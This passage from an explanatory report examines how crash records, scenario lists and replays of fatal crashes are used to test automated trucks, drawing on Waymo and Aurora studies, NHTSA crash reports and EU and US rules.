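The researchers then selected events in which the driver had not braked beforehand and the vehicle ahead stayed the same throughout. The first group consists of 117 collision warnings at more than 70 km/h on motorway-type roads. In about 31% of them, the driver kept a foot on the accelerator after the warning. In another 2.6%, the driver accelerated again, possibly to override the system. There was no camera in the cab, so it is unclear whether these drivers were inattentive or thought the warning unnecessary. Petersen's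 concern about overriding is therefore plausible but has not been measured.

The second group consists of 56 cases of full emergency braking. Nine drivers never braked, and their trucks would probably have crashed without the system. The trucks were travelling at about 75 km/h and following at an average distance of 17 m, although German law requires trucks to keep 50 m on motorways at speeds above 50 km/h. In 54% of the cases, the truck was less than one second behind the vehicle ahead.

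Few of these situations resemble the tests at motorway speed. Euro NCAP's shortest gap at 80 km/h is 30 m, or 1.35 seconds. A test at 17 m would be hard but possible to pass. At that gap, if the vehicle ahead brakes from 80 km/h at 6 m/s² and the truck can brake at 8 m/s², the truck has about 1.2 seconds before it must brake fully. That is again too short for the 1.4-second warning phase in the 2012 European rule. Petersen had asked for the rule to change so that a truck could brake immediately while warning its driver when the gap is too short to warn first.

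## Do crashes by human drivers make good tests for a truck that drives itself?

Engineers can use crash records to test a truck that drives itself, but they need different cases from those records than they would to test a system that assists a driver. In the Volvo and Renault logs, the driver was already braking in 77% of events when the collision warning sounded. A self-driving truck has nobody in the cab to brake, so its automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, has to detect the danger and respond alone.

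### The crashes that assistance studies leave out

The AEROFLEX researchers left 113 GIDAS cases off their list because another vehicle had run into the back of the truck. A driverless truck will be hit from behind too, and the way it drives affects how often this happens. If it brakes hard for a plastic bag, a car may drive into its trailer. It also has to handle cars that cut in front of it and oncoming vehicles that drift into its lane.

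*Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (2026) shows roughly how the mix of crashes could shift. It analyses 53 serious truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026 and attributes 31 of them (58.5%) to the truck driver and 13 (24.5%) to other vehicles. If an automated truck avoided all 31, which is optimistic, the 13 crashes attributed to other vehicles would make up 59% of the remaining 22. The researchers collected the cases themselves, so the shares do not describe North American truck crashes in general.

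Some crashes where the human driver was at fault make easy tests for an automated truck. In the AEROFLEX rear-end cases with a recorded error, about three-quarters of the truck drivers failed to notice something they could have seen. An automated truck is not distracted by a phone, so a queue of stopped traffic in plain view on a dry road mainly tests whether its sensors work. In the right-turn crashes, the cab often hid the cyclist from the driver. Sensors on the outside of the truck have different blind spots, so the cyclist positions that were hardest for the human driver may not be the hardest for the system.

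### Failures without a human precedent

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. According to the US accident investigation agency NTSB, six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash. Human drivers also passed the bus illegally, but the causes that crash investigators code for human drivers do not include a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

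Automated vehicles also hit things that human drivers usually notice. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) presents an NHTSA analysis of reported crashes with automated vehicles. In 106 of them, a light vehicle with no safety driver on board drove into something in front of it. Chains, cables or ropes were involved in 12% of these crashes and automatic gate arms in 10%. A truck could encounter both at a depot entrance, where no AEROFLEX scenario takes place.

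Crash records from human drivers also leave out failures of a sensor or computer that was doing the driving, though they include equipment defects such as bad brakes. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, has backup systems that take control when a primary system has a problem, according to Government Technology. To test them, engineers must switch off parts of the system during otherwise ordinary driving, and a crash database can't help them decide which parts to switch off or when.

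### How Waymo builds its scenario list

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and has also developed automated trucks, uses crash records as one of several sources of test scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. It covers only conflicts in which another road user does something surprising and the automated vehicle has to react. Waymo calls the first the initiator and the second the responder.

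The scenario list grows in five steps.

1. **Combine.** Engineers describe conflicts in a fixed vocabulary of road users, starting and ending positions, manoeuvres, road features and traffic controls, and generate the possible combinations.
2. **Remove.** They delete combinations that cannot lead to a conflict and those outside the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to drive. If the system never turns left across oncoming traffic, the list needs no such turns.
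3. **Add difficulties.** They add features that could affect the system's performance, such as hidden objects, steep slopes and low sun.
4. **Compare with human crashes.** They check that the list covers every known type of crash in national databases, including FARS and CRSS. Crash data and recordings of everyday driving also supply realistic speeds and accelerations.
5. **Compare with test drives.** When a test vehicle meets a conflict that is missing from the list, engineers add it.

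Engineers use crash records to check a list of test scenarios they have already derived by logic. Kusano and colleagues do not rely on crash files alone because the files lack pre-crash detail and miss some collisions. Waymo fills the gaps with recordings of crashes and near-crashes, including some from SHRP2 and dashcams.

The choice of test scenarios depends heavily on where the vehicle will drive. When Waymo extended its taxi service from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco and central Phoenix, it recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians. Engineers kept the scenarios common to both areas, dropped roundabouts, and added cases such as a pedestrian who breaks out of a crowd or jumps from the back of a delivery truck. A truck that drives only on motorways would need few of these scenarios but many more at high speed.

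The final set for the new service had more than 13,000 concrete scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. To check the set, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when one of its test drivers had taken over from the system. Although the set had been checked against national crash files, it did not cover 106 of these collisions (25%), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways.

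Waymo runs all the scenarios in simulation, mostly with sensor data recorded on a test track, and repeats about 70 on a track to check the simulation. Kusano and colleagues expect this approach to be harder for highway trucks, because the soft dummy vehicles have a limited top speed and truck tests involve more mass and speed. More scenarios would therefore have to be fully synthetic, and their results would depend on how realistically the simulation reproduces what the sensors detect.

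### An attentive driver as the pass mark

In some conflicts no driver could avoid a collision, so Waymo cannot require its system to avoid every one. It compares the system with a simulated human driver who is sober, rested and looking at the danger. Kusano and colleagues call this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The model estimates the driver's response time from how quickly the danger develops, with shorter times for sudden events than for gradual ones. It then simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best outcome for the comparison.

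No real driver is always as attentive as the model. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it was the responder. To pass, the automated system must have no more collisions than the model, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. Both requirements apply to vehicles, to pedestrians and cyclists, and within each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, so good results in one group cannot make up for poor ones in another. In the evaluation for San Francisco and central Phoenix, the system met these criteria.

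Waymo also uses the model to choose scenarios. If the model always passes or always fails, a scenario says little about how the system compares with it. Engineers vary the model's response time and test whether its failure rate changes significantly within each group. Suppose the model fails in 10% of a group's scenarios and a slightly slower version fails in 14%. With 100 scenarios, the test statistic is

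z = 0.04 / √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 1.3

which is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so engineers would add scenarios. With 300, it would be about 2.3.

Kusano and colleagues argue that adding easy scenarios would not affect the comparison because the system and the model would both pass them. The Freightliner that failed only at low speed is a counterexample, since an attentive driver would have passed the easy test that it failed. Waymo uses other methods to find such faults, including hazard analysis and simulated drives through large amounts of recorded traffic.

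The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so the result cannot be converted into a crash rate, unlike the results of Bosch's weighted GIDAS simulations. Kusano and colleagues do not attempt the conversion.

The pass mark for trucks also needs new data, because the response times come from car drivers. A truck's brakes matter as much as its driver's reactions. Suppose a standing vehicle comes into view 60 m ahead of a truck travelling at 80 km/h that can brake at 6 m/s². An attentive driver who takes one second to respond needs 63 m to stop and hits the vehicle at about 23 km/h. An automated truck that hit it at the same speed would still match the human reference, although one that responded in half a second would stop after about 52 m.

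Rear impacts also need separate treatment. Waymo's collision count excludes crashes in which the automated vehicle is hit only in the rear or while stationary. The injury count includes them, but the method does not estimate whether an evasive manoeuvre causes a crash with someone outside the original conflict. A truck could pass a test by braking for a car that cuts in, but be hit by the vehicle behind when it does the same in real traffic.

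### Replaying fatal truck crashes

Aurora has published two studies that test its own system, the Aurora Driver, on replays of fatal crashes. *Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) covers the motorway route between Dallas and Houston, where the company planned to launch its driverless service. *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (Aurora, 2024) covers part of Interstate 5 in California.

| | Dallas–Houston | Interstate 5 |
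|---|---|---|
| Cases | 29 | 14 |
| Selection | Fatal crashes of human-driven Class 8 trucks on the route, 2018–2022, in which Aurora's system could have been driving the initiating vehicle | Fatal crashes in Sacramento County, 2018–2022, including crashes between other vehicles |
| Role of Aurora's truck | Initiating vehicle | Several, including initiator and responder |
| Analyst | Aurora | Aurora |
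| Reported result | All 29 prevented | The truck would not have caused any |

Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023) reports that Aurora studied 32 fatal crashes in Texas and judged 29 of them relevant to its commercial operations.

The Texas replay mostly tests whether an attentive, rule-following truck would have avoided crashes that a truck started. That is a useful minimum, but it leaves out crashes in which the truck must respond to a conflict started by another road user, a role in which Waymo tests its cars. The Californian replay includes that role, but its claim is weaker because a truck can be in a fatal crash without having caused it.

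The Californian scenarios also differ from the original crashes. In one crash, a car had hit a pedestrian beside a broken-down vehicle near a slip road. Aurora replaced the car with its truck, moved the truck to the slip road and added a difficult merge. The company acknowledges that it varied details from the police reports. Such changes can make a test harder and more useful, but the result no longer shows what would have happened in the original crash.

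Waymo followed a stricter procedure when it replayed crashes for its cars. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) says the company gathered every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, removed those outside the system's operating domain, then reconstructed and simulated the rest. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues published the method in a research paper, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*. Starting with every fatal crash in a place prevents the analyst from choosing convenient ones, but the operating domain still determines which cases remain.

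Even if the Texas cases were a random sample of all such crashes, 29 successes out of 29 would be compatible with a true avoidance rate as low as 90%. For the 14 Californian cases, the lower limit is about 81%. Both limits assume that the replays are accurate, but an error of 5 km/h in a reconstructed speed can turn an avoided crash into a collision. Such an error is unlikely to change the result when a truck approaches a standing queue from far away, but it can when a car cuts in a second before the impact.

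Anyone replaying a crash must also choose when the automated system takes over. If it takes over five seconds before the crash, the truck starts with the human driver's speed and following distance. If it takes over a minute earlier, it may choose a lower speed or a longer gap and never reach the dangerous situation. The earlier start is closer to real use, but it requires assumptions about how other road users would have responded. In the simulation standard that Schuldes and colleagues use, the driver model can change another vehicle's speed but keeps it on its recorded path, so the model cannot simulate a driver swerving around the truck.

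Aurora also trains its system on thousands of variations of NHTSA's standard collision types. Good results on crashes that resemble the training cases are weaker evidence than good results on crashes held out for testing. A developer could make a replay more convincing by stating which cases its engineers had already used.

The largest gap in any replay of crashes is that it leaves out the journeys human drivers completed safely. Suppose 5,000 heavy trucks a day used the Texas route over the five years, making about 9.1 million trips. A system that prevented all 29 fatal crashes but caused one new fatal crash in every 315,000 trips would leave the number of fatal crashes unchanged, and replaying the original 29 would not reveal any of the new ones.

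### What automated trucks have crashed into so far

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required developers and operators to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counts 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which the automated driving system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Only 37 of them (2.5%) involved heavy vehicles, and the analysis breaks down crash types only for the 1,437 that involved light vehicles.

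With 37 cases, even a complete breakdown would be imprecise. If half of the crashes were rear-end collisions, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 34% to 66%. Each further split by road, speed or the truck's role would widen the interval.

Crashes of automated light vehicles look quite different from those of human-driven trucks. In 97% of their rear-end crashes, another vehicle struck the automated one, while in the AEROFLEX data the truck was the striking vehicle in 106 of 219 rear-end crashes (48%). The automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of the light-vehicle crashes with the system engaged.

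Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of automated vehicles from all operators with crashes of human-driven vehicles in CRSS. Jang used a language model to code the operators' narratives into the police file's crash types, and kept only the more serious crashes because operators must report many that the police would never hear of. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, compared with 100 for human drivers.

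If driverless trucks had the same mix of rear-end crashes as the driverless vehicles in Jang's data, AEROFLEX's 113 cases of a truck being struck from behind would correspond to about 14 cases of a truck striking the vehicle ahead, instead of 106. Striking the vehicle ahead, the project's top scenario, would then be much rarer than being struck from behind, which the project left out. But nearly all of Jang's driverless crashes involve robotaxis in cities, and a loaded truck on a motorway needs far more room to stop.

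These figures describe the mix of crashes but cannot show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that this requires exposure data. The reports may also be incomplete, and several can describe the same crash. Jang reduced 3,773 filings to 2,668 separate incidents before applying further exclusions.

Two of the pitfalls that Jang found would affect trucks at least as much as cars:

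- **Towing.** In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, and in 159 only the other party was. Operators collect a vehicle that cannot resume driving by itself, however slight the damage, so towing is a poor sign of severity. A driverless truck stranded on a motorway will need recovery too.
- **Empty vehicles.** Nobody was on board in 52% of driverless crashes, and this accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in injuries between automated and human-driven vehicles. A driverless freight truck usually carries nobody. If it leaves the road and hits no one, an injury-only database such as GIDAS will not include the crash at all.

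The operators supply the narratives. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle, but the language model identified only seven of these from the text. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end comparison.

In the best-documented crash of an automated truck, another vehicle created the conflict. On 5 May 2022, a Waymo truck with a safety operator at the wheel was heading for Dallas on Interstate 45 when another truck moved into its lane, hit it and drove away. *Behind the scenes of Waymo’s worst automated truck crash* describes the injuries as moderate. Aurora reports a similar near miss, in which a speeding driver cut in front of its truck with less than 3.5 feet (1.1 m) to spare. A test list limited to crashes that the truck caused would omit both situations.

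Many automated trucks still carry someone who can intervene, so their record is a poor guide to how they would drive without that person. In September 2026, Kodiak's trucks were running between Dallas and Houston with a safety observer on board, and the company planned to remove the observer by the end of the year (*Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026).

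Using crash counts to show that driverless trucks are safer than human drivers would take a long time. To show with 95% confidence that it beats the German rate of 390 injury crashes per billion kilometres, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 7.7 million km without an injury crash. To show the same for deaths, at about nine per billion kilometres, it would have to drive about 330 million km without a death. Motorways are safer than the average road, so a fair comparison for highway trucks would require even greater distances.

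### What the rules require of a scenario set

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets conditions for approving automated vehicles, divides scenarios into nominal and critical ones (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023, *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*). Nominal scenarios are regular, reasonably foreseeable situations that require no emergency action, while critical scenarios involve unexpected conditions, such as sudden traffic conflicts or weather, that require it. The vehicle must be able to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in its operating domain, including those that engineers derive or extrapolate beyond the recorded data.

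A set of past crashes alone cannot satisfy the requirement to consider reasonably foreseeable situations. GIDAS might contain a car that cuts in 10 m ahead of a truck at 80 km/h. The developer would also have to consider an 8 m gap or a wet road if these are reasonably foreseeable, even with no such crash on file. It is hard to judge where "reasonably foreseeable" ends. Crash and traffic data can inform that judgement, but a very small sample cannot show that a situation is too rare to consider.

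Song and colleagues interviewed 13 people from seven companies in Sweden that work on automated driving. They found that the companies cooperate little on identifying critical scenarios and that every method has weaknesses, and they recommend combining several methods. Existing databases help only partly. Schuldes and colleagues describe three, PEGASUS, Sakura and ADScene, that were built around motorway traffic and so suit long-haul trucks better than city delivery trucks. Sakura takes its scenarios from consumer tests and an international standard, so its users cannot directly tell how much of a particular operating domain the scenarios cover.

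According to Kusano and colleagues, draft UN guidelines from September 2022 for validating automated driving systems proposed scenario tests as part of certification. The drafts divide scenarios into functional, logical and concrete ones, as the German projects do. The international standard ISO 34502, which Kusano and colleagues also followed, allows two kinds of pass mark. A developer can set a maximum rate for dangerous behaviour, such as once in a given number of hours, or require the system to prevent every crash that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented. Using a maximum rate requires exposure data, while the comparison with a human driver requires a model of that driver, which is still largely missing for trucks.

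The United States has no comparable federal requirement for trucks. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation's strategy of 3 September 2026 sets priorities up to 2030 but changes no regulation. The department expects safety standards for automated driving systems and a proposal from FMCSA on how driverless trucks should be operated, inspected, repaired and maintained. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) invites comments on how the agency should grant exemptions for commercial use of automated vehicles. Until binding standards take effect, American developers decide for themselves which crashes to replay, which scenarios to add and what counts as a pass.
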